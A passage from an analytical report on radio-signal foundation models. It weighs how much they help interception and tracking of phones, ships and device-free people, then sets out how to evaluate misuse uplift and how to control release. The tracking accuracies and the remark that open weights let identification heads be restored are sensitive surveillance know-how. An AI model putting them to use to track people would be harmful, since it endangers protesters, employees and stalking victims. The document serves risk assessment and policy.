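The public evidence supports much less than has been claimed for the system. The article appears to be based on *Intelligent Cognition Technology for Battlefield Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which Yang co-wrote and which appeared in the same journal. Its abstract proposes a system architecture and methods for processing wide bands, estimating signals' properties and recognising modulation and jamming. It describes these as an effective solution, but gives no accuracy figures and mentions no field trial. The newspaper's suggestion that American units could lose their communications is a prediction about how the equipment might be used.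 Asia Times and Shephard Media's *China’s AI developments in electronic surveillance extends to battlefield* repeated the claims without independently confirming them.

None of this shows that the system reads encrypted messages or uses a foundation model. Chinese researchers do want to use such models to manage the spectrum. *电磁频谱认知智能关键技术与未来展望* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), a review, describes them as a driving technology for a cycle of sensing, decision and action, but that is a direction for research.

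Foundation models trained on radio signals could plausibly help interception, and other work is making wide-band monitoring possible with less power. The University of Maryland's *Always-On System Unmasks Covert Signals Across the Radio Spectrum* describes a low-power monitor that its developers demonstrated over about 400 MHz in 2026.

### Do encryption and access still set the limits?

Even if all these results hold, models may matter little, because an eavesdropper still needs readable data, permission or opportunity to collect it, and an antenna in the right place. The evidence from 5G largely supports this view. Mansour Bahar and colleagues found that directional transmission, encryption and the need for specialised equipment all constrain passive attacks, though they don't conclude that such attacks are infeasible in general.

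The argument is convincing when applied to private individuals. Even with a better classifier, they would still need a receiver near the target and the key to any encrypted messages. If the link is unencrypted and uses a public format, they don't need the classifier.

Encryption protects less against anyone who can use patterns in the signal. Crosshair worked without breaking any cipher. It also avoided the difficulty of intercepting 5G base stations' narrow beams, because phones radiate in all directions. It still needed a nearby receiver, so placement was the main obstacle in that case. Deep-TEMPEST also bypassed encryption and needed a nearby receiver.

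Access to signals limits states less, since many already collect them with ships, aircraft, satellites and ground stations. Such a state may have far more recordings than its analysts can examine, so better sorting would help it immediately. Better sorting could also help a smaller state or a company that can collect signals but has few specialists, and it would help a spectrum authority search its own recordings for illegal transmitters.

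Stored recordings also weaken the protection that access limits provide. Someone who keeps an archive can run a model published next year on signals collected today, and the senders will not be able to change what was recorded. Strong encryption should still protect the content of those signals, but not the record of who transmitted and when.

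## How much such models could help tracking

To track someone by radio, an observer has to know both where a signal came from and whether it belongs to the same person or device as an earlier one. Locating a transmitter gives only its position, so the observer also needs emitter identification, which means recognising the transmitter when it appears again. Software can also sense a person who carries no device by looking for patterns in how the body alters Wi-Fi signals passing between, say, a router and a laptop.

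Suppose someone carries a phone from a café to a station. Locating the phone's signals gives two points on a map, and recognition shows that both points belong to the same phone. If they leave the phone at home, neither method can follow them, but sensing might still detect a person moving through a room with Wi-Fi.

Pretraining could improve all of these abilities, though the evidence is strongest for location. *Radiance-Field Guided Pretraining* (2025) reports that, with a fifth of the labelled training data, a pretrained model's average error in locating a transmitter was 14 to 30 per cent lower than that of the same network trained from scratch, across four test scenes. With three fifths of the data, the error was 17 to 47 per cent lower, so pretraining still helped when more labels were available. *Foundation Models for Wireless Localization* (2026) also reports better accuracy and better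 transfer to new places, but in simulations that trace the paths of radio waves.

Most tests of such models are fairly easy. Of the 30 models for sensing and location that Pacheco Huachaca and colleagues list, developers tested eight only on data from the same source as the pretraining data, and another 13 only on data from a related source. The models also need measurements from receivers that cover the area, which a phone network already has but a private individual usually does not.

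### Ships followed from orbit

Companies already sell data on the movements of ships. Large ships on international voyages must broadcast their identity and position in a format called AIS, but crews who smuggle, fish illegally or evade sanctions sometimes switch the broadcasts off or falsify them. HawkEye 360, an American company, and Unseenlabs, a French one, sell location data that doesn't depend on AIS. Their satellites pick up other emissions from ships, such as navigation radar, and estimate where each came from. Both companies had satellites in orbit by 2019, several years before the first radio foundation models.

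The time between satellite passes limits how closely anyone can follow a ship this way, and a better model would not shorten it. A better model might help an analyst decide whether a radar detected this morning is the same one detected last night. That is easier at sea than in a city. A ship travelling at 20 knots covers at most 240 nautical miles in 12 hours, so only a few vessels may be plausible matches. EMind was 57 per cent accurate on 112 ship transmitters. A model that accurate would be of little use for searching a whole ocean, but it could help an analyst choose among five candidates.

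A government or company without satellites can buy the existing service, so the fair measure of a model's uplift is what it adds to that service.

### Bluetooth fingerprints in public places

Phones, watches and headphones send short Bluetooth messages all day, for instance so that nearby devices can find them. Many devices change the address in these messages every 10 to 15 minutes, but their hardware fingerprints may still identify them, as with Wi-Fi.

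*Evaluating Physical-Layer BLE Location Tracking Attacks on Mobile Devices* (Givehchian, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2022) reports a field study of how often this happens.

| Setting | Devices | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Six coffee shops, a library and a food court | 162 | About 40% never confused with another device; on average 1.21% false matches and 2.5% misses |
| The exit of a busy room, over 20 hours | 647 | 47.1% with a fingerprint that no other device shared |
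| Known devices, tested again 2 to 7 days later | 17 | 3.21% misses and 3.5% false matches |

The first two rows don't mean that fingerprints become more distinctive in a larger crowd. For the 647 devices, the researchers divided the range of possible fingerprints into 2,500 cells and called a device unique if it was alone in its cell. With 10,000 devices, each cell would hold four on average, and far fewer devices would be unique.

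The errors had several causes. Devices with similar chips resembled each other, so the system confused one Apple product with another 1.91 per cent of the time, but Apple products with other brands only 0.15 per cent of the time. A demanding game warmed one phone by about 10 °C, which shifted its frequency enough to risk confusing it with others. Some phones also transmitted much more strongly than others, and each receiver added its own errors.

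Givehchian and colleagues also followed a volunteer's iPhone for an hour, with about 30 other devices nearby. Their system correctly showed when the phone was at home, apart from one false match lasting 50 seconds. They still concluded that successfully tracking a particular target is "essentially a matter of luck", because only some people own a device with an unusual fingerprint.

UC San Diego, where the researchers worked, stressed in its announcement that the method reveals nothing about a device's owner. This does little to protect someone whose pursuer already knows which phone they carry.

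The system used ordinary statistics. In the team's early experiments, neural networks had needed much more training data, and pretraining might reduce that need. A network might also find differences that the team's few measurements missed. But a network could not separate two phones whose signals are effectively the same. The few-shot results for Wi-Fi transmitters also suggest that a handful of recordings is still not enough.

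Later work has helped both trackers and their targets. The 2025 survey *Physical Layer-Based Device Fingerprinting for Wireless Security* lists a 2025 paper on identifying Bluetooth devices from weak signals and a 2024 paper by some of the same San Diego researchers on obscuring Bluetooth fingerprints.

Other researchers have tracked devices without hardware fingerprints. According to *Learning to Link* (2026), several studies have linked a Bluetooth device's successive addresses using other information in its transmissions, even when the device changed its address correctly. *CrossLink* (2026) reviews tracking methods for 4G, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, and hardware fingerprinting is only one of them. An assessor should therefore compare a foundation model with these methods as well as with older fingerprinting systems. No one appears to have repeated the 2022 field study with a radio foundation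 model.

### One target among 10,000 devices

As with open-set identification, a detector that searches 10,000 devices for one phone and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the others will raise about 100 false alarms. Even if it finds the phone every time, the chance that any flagged device is the target is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.01 \times 9{,}999} \approx 1 \text{ per cent}.$$

A tracker can reduce false matches by waiting for repeated matches. If the same devices are present each time and the errors are independent, the expected number of false matches left after $k$ sightings is $9{,}999 \times 0.01^k$, which is about 1 after two sightings and 0.01 after three.

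The errors are unlikely to be independent if some devices resemble the target. Suppose 50 of the other devices have nearly the same fingerprint as the target and match every time, while the rest match by chance 0.5 per cent of the time. The first sighting still gives about 100 false alarms, but later sightings would not eliminate the 50 devices that always match.

| Sightings that must all match | False matches, independent errors | False matches, 50 lookalikes |
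|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 1 | 50 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 50 |

Requiring repeated matches over time filters out random false matches, but not those caused by devices whose signals resemble the target's. The field study points towards this second kind of error, since false matches often lasted longer than one ten-second interval and were more common between products of the same manufacturer. Requiring more matches also makes it easier to lose the target. With a 2.5 per cent chance of a miss each time, a rule that requires three matches would miss the target about 7 per cent of the time, even if the misses were independent.

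An assessor should therefore ask which errors a new model removes. If it only averages out noise, an observer with an older tool could get much the same result by collecting signals for longer. A model that can tell lookalikes apart adds more, because extra collection time would not let the older tool do that.

The number of devices nearby matters as much as the model. With 30 other devices instead of 9,999, the same detector would produce 0.3 false alarms on average. This helps explain why the test with the volunteer went so well, and why a method may still threaten someone at home even if it fails across a city.

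### Identifying people who carry no device

*BFId* (Todt, Morsbach and Strufe, 2025) describes the largest test so far of identifying people from Wi-Fi signals alone. Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology recorded 197 people walking along a set path indoors. They used the reports that Wi-Fi devices send to a router about how its signals reach them, which change as a person walks past. Among the 161 people with usable recordings, a simple neural network identified the right person 99.5 per cent of the time, compared with 0.6 per cent for guessing. It still worked reliably when people carried a backpack or a crate, or walked faster than usual.

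The researchers also checked whether the network had learned something about the people. They gave it recordings of the empty room made just before or after a participant's visit, and it almost never linked them to that participant, so it's unlikely that the network was just recognising the conditions in the room at the time.

However, the test was much easier than following strangers through a city. The participants were 23 years old on average and could not wear baggy clothes, skirts, dresses or heels. The test was closed-set, so the network never had to reject a stranger. Each person's recordings also seem to come from a single visit of up to an hour, so the network may have learned to recognize that day's shoes as well as the person's gait. Todt and colleagues leave long-term robustness an open question.

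Accuracy also depended heavily on where the devices were placed. When the researchers trained the network on signals from one position and tested it on another, its accuracy was usually below 5 per cent. Between the two most similar positions, accuracy reached a little over 25 per cent at best.

Todt and colleagues did not use a foundation model, but pretraining seems to help when the location changes. In *Scale What Counts, Mask What Matters*, Jiang, Yan and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model on about 1.3 million samples of Wi-Fi measurements from 14 datasets, then fine-tuned it to identify 11 people by their walk. The table compares this model with a network trained from scratch.

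| Test | From scratch | Pretrained and fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar settings | 96.2% | 98.6% |
| A new walking route | 92.7% | 94.9% |
| A new room | 50.4% | 66.1% |

In a new room, pretraining removed almost a third of the errors, but the model still misidentified one walk in three among only 11 people. Jiang and colleagues found that adding pretraining data steadily improved accuracy in new settings, while making the model larger helped very little. The amount of suitable data is therefore a more important warning sign than the number of parameters.

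Public data on identity is scarce. Eckhoff, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *UniCSI Towards a Universal Wi-Fi CSI Encoder for Ubiquitous Human Sensing*, collected 25 public Wi-Fi datasets for a model developed at Huawei. The three datasets for identifying people cover only 11, 12 and 14 people. Computing power is much less of a limit, since pretraining took under 15 hours on one graphics processor. The model accepts measurements from many kinds of Wi-Fi equipment without first converting them to one format. Eckhoff and colleagues report that, on difficult tests in new settings, designs with a fixed format fell towards chance accuracy while theirs continued to work. If that holds for identity, a company with recordings of thousands of customers could probably go well beyond the published results.

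### Privacy harms

Researchers often present Wi-Fi sensing as more private than cameras, as both Jiang and colleagues and Eckhoff and colleagues do. Wi-Fi sensing records no faces, which is an advantage in a bathroom or a hospital ward. But both teams' data include tasks that require the model to identify people, and Todt and colleagues regard identifying people this way as an attack on privacy, whatever the purpose.

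Tracking can harm people even if the observer never learns their names. Todt and colleagues imagine an oppressive state that uses a coffee shop's Wi-Fi to record people passing on their way to a protest. Its agents could later wait for the same people to walk past the shop on an ordinary day. Leaving their phones at home would not protect the protesters, and those who avoided streets with cameras might not think about the shop's Wi-Fi.

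People can see a camera and may be able to object to it. *Cross-Domain Inference for Human Localization* (2026) points out that radio surveillance is much less apparent. This makes consent difficult and abuse hard to discover afterwards.

Inaccurate tracking also causes harm. In the example with 10,000 devices, about 100 people would come under suspicion because their phones resembled someone else's. The observer would also have to collect signals from everyone to find the target. If people learn that such a system exists, some may stay away from a clinic, a place of worship or a demonstration, whether or not the system works.

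Technical protection is still weak. According to *Protecting Human Activity Signatures in Compressed IEEE 802.11 CSI Feedback* (2025), most existing defences for Wi-Fi measurements give no formal guarantee of privacy and often make the connection worse. The paper proposes a replacement with such a guarantee. Todt and colleagues found no promising defence that was ready for real networks.

### A stalker, a company, a police force and an army

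A stalker probably gains the least from a foundation model. Bluetooth tags for finding lost keys already report their position wherever other people's phones pass by, while a receiver that recognises radio fingerprints covers only one place. *AirCatch* (2026), a paper on tracing hidden tags, cites several studies of stalking with them. A stalker who knows where the victim lives also has only a few people to tell apart, and ordinary statistics were enough to do that in the volunteer test. As with jamming, a cheap product with a reliable model built in would change this estimate.

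A company is better placed to use such a model. A shop, landlord or employer can install receivers permanently and record the same people every day. An employer also has a list of everyone who should be in the building, so its situation is close to the closed-set tests in which these systems do best. Mistakes matter little to a company that only wants a rough count of returning customers. Most companies would gain only modestly, because they already have loyalty cards, apps, entry passes and cameras. A company that wants to follow people who have declined all of these would gain more. General pretraining could also make it easier to extend a system from one building to the next.

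Police can often get location records from phone companies and video from cameras, so a model would add most where a suspect carries no phone or uses one that the police can't link to a name. A false match does more damage in policing than in a shop, because it could lead to a search or an arrest. A careful force would treat a match as a lead and look for other evidence, but a force that answers to no court may not care about false matches. Low accuracy is therefore a poor safeguard where the potential for abuse is greatest.

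A military mostly wants to follow ships, aircraft, vehicles and radars. It may already have satellites and trained analysts, so pretraining would help it most with radars it has rarely recorded. The base-rate problem is less severe here because there are fewer warships than phones and analysts can check a match against other sensors. But if commanders acted on a match without checking it, an error could kill people. As with jamming, a major power's gain may be small in proportion but large in total.

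On present evidence, these models would give the most help in tracking private individuals to organisations that already control many receivers, such as large companies and states with few legal limits on surveillance. Publishing a model's weights would not give anyone else those receivers.

### Rescue, illegal transmitters and drones

The same abilities have valuable uses. A model that locates weak signals more accurately could help rescuers find a missing walker's phone. Such models could also help a spectrum authority find an illegal transmitter sooner, or a coastguard find a fishing boat that had switched off its broadcasts. *Generative AI Meets Wireless Sensing* (Yang, Chi and colleagues, 2025) lists fall detection and drone detection and tracking among the uses of wireless sensing.

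Rescuers can also accept errors that would be intolerable in policing. If a system gives them five places to search and the missing person is at one of them, the four false alarms may matter little. An airport can tolerate fewer false alarms, since a false drone alarm could stop flights.

Few of these uses require the model to recognise an individual. Rescuers need a position, a fall detector has to detect that someone has fallen, and an airport can usually act on the presence and type of a drone. Investigators may want to know whether the same drone or illegal transmitter has returned, but that doesn't require identifying people by their walk or their phone. A developer could therefore leave personal identification out of the product and keep most of the benefit.

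Open weights make this separation easy to undo. Jiang and colleagues used the same pretraining method to improve recognition of activities, gestures and individual people, adding only a small head and fine-tuning for each task. Anyone with the encoder and suitable labelled recordings could try to restore identification.

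## Testing a radio model for harmful capability

Published accuracy scores show how well a radio model classifies recordings. To find out whether the model would help someone jam, intercept or track, an evaluator has to compare it with the tools that person already has, under the conditions that person would face.

### What official guidance covers

The most detailed official advice on such tests is a draft misuse guideline from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of NIST. It is voluntary and apparently unfinished. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* gives 15 March 2025 as the deadline for comments on the second draft, and no final version seems to have followed. The guideline defines a dual-use foundation model as having at least tens of billions of parameters, which excludes PReD, with 8.6 billion, and the largest Radio-FM, with about 0.1 billion.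 But most of its advice on testing doesn't depend on size, so it also applies to radio models.

The institute has since changed its name twice. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the government plans to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to a news report relayed by Reuters in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). On 24 November 2026 the centre asked for comments on a draft about measuring uplift, as NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's new term for AI (Terrill, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, 2026).

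NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes another draft, which deals only with language models. An August 2026 framework for organisations that want to design their own evaluations may suit radio better. It covers statistical machine-learning models as well as chatbots, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

### An evaluation in seven steps

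Suppose a developer plans to publish a model pretrained on Wi-Fi and Bluetooth recordings but worries that employers will use it to follow staff who have refused to be tracked. The evaluator should settle seven things before testing the model.

1. **The feared outcome and the actor.** The U.S. AI Safety Institute calls this a threat profile. It names who might misuse the model, for what task, how the model would help and how harm would follow. Here, an employer with receivers in its own offices recognises one employee's phone from day to day and learns whom that person meets. "Tracking" alone would be too vague to test. The institute advises developers to write these profiles before they train the model.
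2. **The comparison.** The employer already has entry passes, cameras and perhaps older fingerprinting software. The model's score means little without theirs.
3. **Data the model has not seen.** The institute advises developers to avoid overlap between training and test data and to measure whatever remains. Whole recording sessions should go to either training or testing, and the safest test data are recordings made after pretraining ended.
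4. **Distribution shift.** The evaluator adapts the model in one week and one building, then tests it in a later week, with other receivers and in another building. Changing one condition at a time shows what causes a failure. Changing them all together is closer to what the employer would face. Since the employer could retrain the model, the evaluator should also count how many new labels restore its accuracy.
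5. **Unknown signals.** Most phones near an office belong to visitors and passers-by, and in a large crowd even a low error rate produces many false alarms. Small tests can't measure low rates. If a model wrongly accepts none of $n$ unknown phones, the true rate could still be about $3/n$ (the upper 95 per cent limit), which is 1 per cent for 300 phones. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 phones and no errors.
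6. **An end result.** What matters is how many meetings the employer reconstructs correctly and how many people it wrongly links. Accuracy on single bursts can rise without changing either.
7. **The finding that would change the release.** The developer might decide to delay publication if the model reconstructs ten more meetings in every 100 than the best alternative. Without a rule written in advance, a developer who is eager to publish can find a reason to discount almost any result.

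For the last step, the institute suggests a margin of safety between the risk measured before release and the risk the developer will accept, because people keep finding new ways to misuse a model after its release. The margin should be larger when the harm is severe or the estimate is uncertain.

### How close the test is to the harm

Evaluators can rarely test a harmful use in full, so the institute's draft sorts tests by how closely they resemble that use. Its examples come mostly from biology and computer security, but the same scale applies to the employer's case.

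| Relation to the feared use | Example |
|---|---|
| Close match | Reconstructing the meetings of volunteers who have agreed to it |
| Safe substitute | Following numbered pieces of equipment instead of people |
| One step of the task | Recognising a phone again the next day |
| Similar ability | Identifying devices in a public Wi-Fi dataset |
| Simpler task | Telling ten phones apart in a quiet room |

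Failure in the lower rows is more informative than success. A model that can't tell ten phones apart in a quiet room is very unlikely to follow one through an office, but passing the first test doesn't rule out failing the second. The institute therefore recommends starting with quick tests, then using slower, more precise ones if the quick tests don't rule out the danger.

Improving one step can also matter less than the model's score on that step suggests. If a harmful project has three independent steps with success rates of 90, 50 and 20 per cent, it succeeds 9 per cent of the time. A model that raises the middle rate from 50 to 90 per cent raises the project's success rate to about 16 per cent. Scores may predict outcomes even less well for models that give written advice, because word overlap with a reference answer doesn't measure whether the advice works.

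### Three comparison arms

To isolate what pretraining contributes, the evaluator gives the same task to three systems, or arms.

- The existing tools are the best software the actor could already get, including conventional signal processing.
- The narrow model starts from scratch and learns from a fixed set of labelled recordings.
- The pretrained model starts from the developer's weights and gets the same labelled recordings and the same working time as the narrow model.

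Two invented results show why all of them are needed.

| | Existing tools | Narrow model from scratch | Pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 60% | 72% | 74% |
| Case B | 72% | 60% | 74% |

In case A, a test that leaves out the narrow model would attribute a 14-point gain to pretraining, although anyone with the same labels could get 12 of those points by training an ordinary network. In case B, a test that leaves out existing tools would also show a 14-point gain, although software the actor already has scores only two points lower than the foundation model. For an actor who can use either alternative, the uplift is two points in both cases. For an actor who can run a finished model but can't train one, the uplift in case A is 14 points.

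The models must get the same number of labeled examples, because a model with more would probably do better regardless of pretraining. Pretraining mainly reduces the number of labels a model needs, so the evaluator should repeat the comparison with, say, ten, 100 and 1,000 examples per class. The evaluator can then report how many labels each model needs to reach a useful score.

Equal time means equal working hours and equal computing, including failed attempts. If a developer tries 50 settings for the new model and one for its rival, the result partly reflects the extra effort. Pretraining should not count if the weights will be public, because someone who downloads them doesn't have to repeat it.

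The institute advises evaluators to get the best performance they can out of the model, fine-tuning it if necessary, and to allow for actors with more resources than the evaluator. Evaluators have to put the same effort into the alternatives to the model, or the test will exaggerate the uplift.

A model that answers questions in plain language needs a trial with people. The evaluator would randomly assign novices to use either ordinary tools alone or the same tools plus the model, then compare what each group achieves.

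### What 300 questions can show

If Shen and colleagues had chosen a different 300 questions for each EM-Bench task, the scores would have been slightly different. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions correctly, the 95 per cent margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For $p = 0.8$ and $n = 300$, that is about 4.5 percentage points in either direction.

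On one radar-measurement task, MERLIN scored 82.1 per cent and Qwen3-VL-4B 84.3 per cent. The margin for the difference between two scores is larger, because both are uncertain:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.821 \times 0.179 + 0.843 \times 0.157}{300}} \approx 0.060.$$

Qwen leads MERLIN by 2.2 points, with a margin of error of 6.0 points. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 3.8 points in MERLIN's favour to 8.2 points in Qwen's, so the test does not establish a difference between the two models.

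Both models answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question would be more precise. Qwen got about seven more right. If the models disagreed on 31 questions, with Qwen right on 19 and MERLIN on 12, the margin of error would shrink to about 3.6 points, still wider than Qwen's lead. The lead would be convincing only if Qwen was right on nearly all the questions where the models disagreed. A split of eight to one would pass the usual statistical test, but nine to two would not. The paper gives only overall scores, so readers can't check how the disagreements split.

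MERLIN's unrounded score of 82.13 per cent is probably an average over several runs, because it works out to 246.4 correct answers out of 300, and a single run would give a whole number. Averaging over runs reduces the chance variation in a model's answers, but not the variation that comes from which questions are in the benchmark.

The margin would shrink to the size of the gap at about 2,200 questions per task, and a test with a good chance of detecting a real difference of that size would need roughly twice as many. Combining tasks also shrinks the margin. Over all ten perception tasks, which have 3,000 questions in total, the margin is about 2.2 points, well below MERLIN's lead of 5.3. But comparing two equally good models on each of the ten tasks separately gives up to a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one "significant" difference.

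These calculations assume that the test items are independent, but radio recordings often aren't. Suppose a test has 3,000 recordings, 150 from each of 20 sessions, and the results within a session have a correlation of 0.1. The recordings then carry about as much information as $3{,}000/(1 + 149 \times 0.1) \approx 189$ independent ones. At 80 per cent accuracy, the margin of error grows from 1.4 to 5.7 percentage points. Adding sessions would reduce the margin much faster than adding recordings to the same sessions.

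Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) offer a more flexible approach in a NIST report on language-model benchmarks. They fit a statistical model that separates sources of variation in the scores and estimates how hard each question is. They illustrate it with 22 language models on three benchmarks. Evaluators could probably adapt the method to radio by treating days, receivers and individual transmitters as sources of variation.

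A wide margin of error also weakens a reassuring result. If a model beats the best existing tool by 2 points with a margin of error of 6, the developer hasn't shown that the uplift is small, because 8 points remains plausible. For a serious harm, the release rule should use the upper end of the range. This gives the developer a reason to run a larger test, since a smaller one would widen the margin and make the model harder to clear for release.

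### The assessment table for Radio-FM

Radio-FM has one of the broadest published evaluations of any radio foundation model. The table shows how much of a misuse assessment an evaluator could complete from the paper by Zhou and colleagues.

| Entry | What the paper reports | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Feared outcome and actor | Nothing | Blank |
| Existing tools | Two other foundation models, but no conventional method | Blank |
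| Same network from scratch, all labels | 74.6% on average for the largest version, against 77.8% with pretraining | Filled |
| Same network from scratch, few labels | Pretrained models only | Blank |
| Equal time | 25 passes through the data in fine-tuning, but no hours | Partly filled |
| Unseen data | Six of 15 test sets absent from pretraining | Partly filled |
| New day, place or receiver | No separate test | Blank |
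| Accuracy at each SNR | Averages only | Blank |
| Unknown signals and false alarms | Closed-set tests only | Blank |
| Sampling error and repeated training | Nothing | Blank |
| End result | Classification scores only | Blank |
| Finding that would change the release | Nothing | Blank |

Nine of the 12 entries stay blank. The paper set out to present a better model, not to assess its misuse, so the blanks are not a criticism of it, but a reader can't use it to call Radio-FM either safe or dangerous. Even the one filled entry is an average over tasks that are mostly several steps away from any harm.

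Zhou and colleagues could probably supply some of the missing information using data they already have. They could split the results by signal-to-noise ratio, train the same network from scratch on the few-shot sets, repeat the training several times and add a conventional classifier.

Variation between training runs matters more here than sampling error. DeepRadar2022 has 782,000 recordings, and if a fifth of them were in the test set, the sampling margin on Radio-FM's score of 87.5 per cent would be under 0.2 points. That margin doesn't include how much the score would change if the researchers retrained the model from a different random start.

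A test on new days and receivers would take more work. Radio-FM's pretraining data included WiSig, which has many receivers and would otherwise seem ideal. A clean test would need either new recordings or a version of the model pretrained without WiSig.

The paper reports the largest version's 100-shot results in two tables. The 15 scores in one table average 66.1 per cent, but the other gives an average of 71.7 per cent. The 5.6-point difference is larger than that version's whole gain from pretraining, so an evaluator should ask for the original results before relying on either figure.

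To fill in the remaining blanks, the developers mainly have to decide which actor to worry about and how much uplift is too much. Further testing would not settle either question.

### Shielded rooms and simulators

Much of the testing requires no transmission, because a model can classify stored recordings. Judging an end result, such as the effect of jamming, is harder because a developer can't jam a live channel without cutting off real users and, in most countries, breaking the law.

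A shielded room keeps radio waves in, so evaluators can use real equipment without interfering with anyone else's signals. But its walls reflect signals in unusual ways, and it contains none of the radio traffic of a real city. A simulator is cheaper and can repeat the same conditions exactly, but a good score on simulated signals may not carry over to real ones, as with RadioML.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises teams trying to get past a model's safeguards to use substitute tasks that are at least as easy as the real harm. Failure on the substitute then suggests that the harmful task would fail too. A quiet shielded room will often meet this condition, but evaluators need to check, because strong reflections could make some signals harder to recognise than outdoors. If there is doubt, agreement between a simulator, a shielded room and a small authorised outdoor trial is better evidence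 than a very detailed result from any one of them.

A realistic test of tracking collects signals from passers-by, who, unlike volunteers, can't consent. Evaluators can use their own devices as the unknown phones instead, but these will be fewer and less varied than the phones in a real crowd.

### Baselines that are secret

Outside evaluators can't test a major military's classified tools. If they compare a new model with public software instead, they will probably overstate what the model adds for that military.

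A government laboratory could run the model and the classified system on the same recordings and report only whether the model did better. The institute sees a role for government agencies in studying sensitive misuse risks in classified settings, and notes that organisations may need to share some documents only with national security authorities.

This arrangement has serious weaknesses. Outsiders couldn't check the result, and a defence ministry that wants the model for itself has a reason to play down the danger or to keep the model from others. Even a one-word answer could reveal something about the classified system. Many developers would also have no access. Radio-FM's developers, for example, come from Chinese universities and a state-owned defence company, and an American laboratory is unlikely to share its baselines with them.

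Most evaluations do not need to compare the model with classified tools, because public tools are the right baseline for anyone who lacks classified ones. For major militaries, an evaluator can report the model's gain as a range, with the gain over public tools as a likely upper limit, and say that the true figure is unknown.

### When the benchmark becomes training data

Like a good training set, a good test of harmful ability contains realistic recordings, precise questions and correct answers. EM-Bench has the same origin as MERLIN's training data, and 1,200 of its 4,200 items test recommendations for jamming or resisting jamming.

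EM-Bench is about 3 per cent the size of the training set, but Radio-FM's few-shot results suggest that pretraining makes small datasets more useful. A test with enough examples to give a precise score may therefore also have enough to teach a pretrained model the task.

Publishing the test's questions can also make the test less reliable. Later developers may train on them, deliberately or not, and their models' scores would then no longer measure what the models can do with new signals.

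An organiser can avoid both problems by keeping the data private, running each model on it and returning only a score. NIST started such a programme in 2026 with blind test data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme begins with large models that handle images and text, so radio classifiers would need a separate one.

Scores from a private benchmark still reveal something about the test, because a developer who can submit many versions can keep whichever changes raise the score. Limiting the number of submissions and rounding the scores would reduce this. Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Researchers found the errors in the RadioML datasets because anyone could examine the data, and a flawed private benchmark might mislead people for years.

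### Should evaluators publish everything?

The best argument for publishing evaluations in full is that readers can then find the mistakes in them. They can spot the two conflicting averages for Radio-FM only because the paper reports the score for each dataset, not just a one-line summary. Developers also benefit from results that make their models look both capable and harmless, and defenders need details to know which systems to protect first.

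The argument against publishing a full report is that it could help a hostile reader choose a model, by showing which one does best at a harmful task, under which conditions it fails and how much retraining fixes the failures. Results from a realistic test could also expose weaknesses in a radio link that its owner can't quickly repair. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends sharing as much about data and methods as a developer can "without introducing risks to public safety", but this doesn't settle the hard cases.

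For most radio models, the argument for openness is stronger. Researchers already publish how accurately their models identify modulations and transmitters, so adding error margins, results at each SNR, false-alarm rates and the scores of older tools would help assessors much more than jammers. These additions would often make a model look less impressive.

Evaluators should publish less about tests that come close to a real harm, especially those that score advice on jamming or show how to track a particular kind of device. For these tests, they should publish the threat profile in general terms, the comparison arms, the sample sizes, the uplift with its margin, and the release rule. They should withhold the recordings, questions and model answers, but let independent evaluators examine them under supervision. If a test reveals a weakness in a radio link that people depend on, evaluators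 should tell the link's operator before anyone else.

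## Controls on models, data, equipment and use

If an evaluation finds that a radio model would give a stalker, a company or a small armed force more help than its developer can accept, the developer can withhold the model. A government can also restrict exports, recordings, equipment or particular uses. Each measure works only if it denies harmful users something they need and can't easily get elsewhere.

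### Open weights, staged release and hosted access

A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up most control over the model. Users can run it offline, retrain it and add heads that the developer left out, and nobody keeps a record of what they do. But publication also lets a spectrum authority run the model on confidential recordings without sending them anywhere, and it lets outsiders check the developer's claims, as Li and colleagues did when they tested MERLIN's released weights.

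In a staged release, the developer gives the model to a small group first, such as universities and network operators, and to everyone else later. This gives time to repair a vulnerable radio link or run more tests, but only until others can build an equivalent model. Within eight months after MERLIN appeared, Li and colleagues had retrained it from the public data and built LEMMO on a newer open-weight language model, Qwen3.5-4B. Withholding MERLIN's weights while publishing its data would therefore probably have delayed others by only months.

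Publishing only a small version and keeping the largest would withhold little, since Radio-FM's smaller versions are nearly as accurate as its largest.

With hosted access, the model stays on the developer's server. Users send it recordings and receive answers. The developer can refuse customers, limit the tasks and cut off anyone who breaks the rules, but judging a customer's purpose from a file of I/Q samples is harder. Customers can also use the answers as labels to train a copy of the model. The 100-shot test on RadioML 2016.10a used about 22,000 labelled examples, and a customer limited to 1,000 queries a day would need about three weeks to collect that many answers.

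Hosting also works less well for radio models than for text models. A receiver that takes 20 million I/Q samples a second, at four bytes each, produces 640 megabits of data a second, which few users could upload continuously. A phone company might also break privacy law by sending its customers' signals to an outside server.

| | Open weights | Staged release | Hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer controls | The release date | Who gets the model first | Customers, tasks and number of queries |
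| What escapes control | All later use | Leaks and independent copies | The purpose of a recording; copies trained on the answers |
| Cost to research | Very little | Delay and unequal access | Little chance to examine the model or use confidential data |

A developer worried about one task, such as identifying people's phones, might publish the encoder but keep the head for that task on its own servers. This would stop people who can't train a head themselves, but would do little against a company with its own receivers and labelled recordings.

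### Size thresholds miss these models

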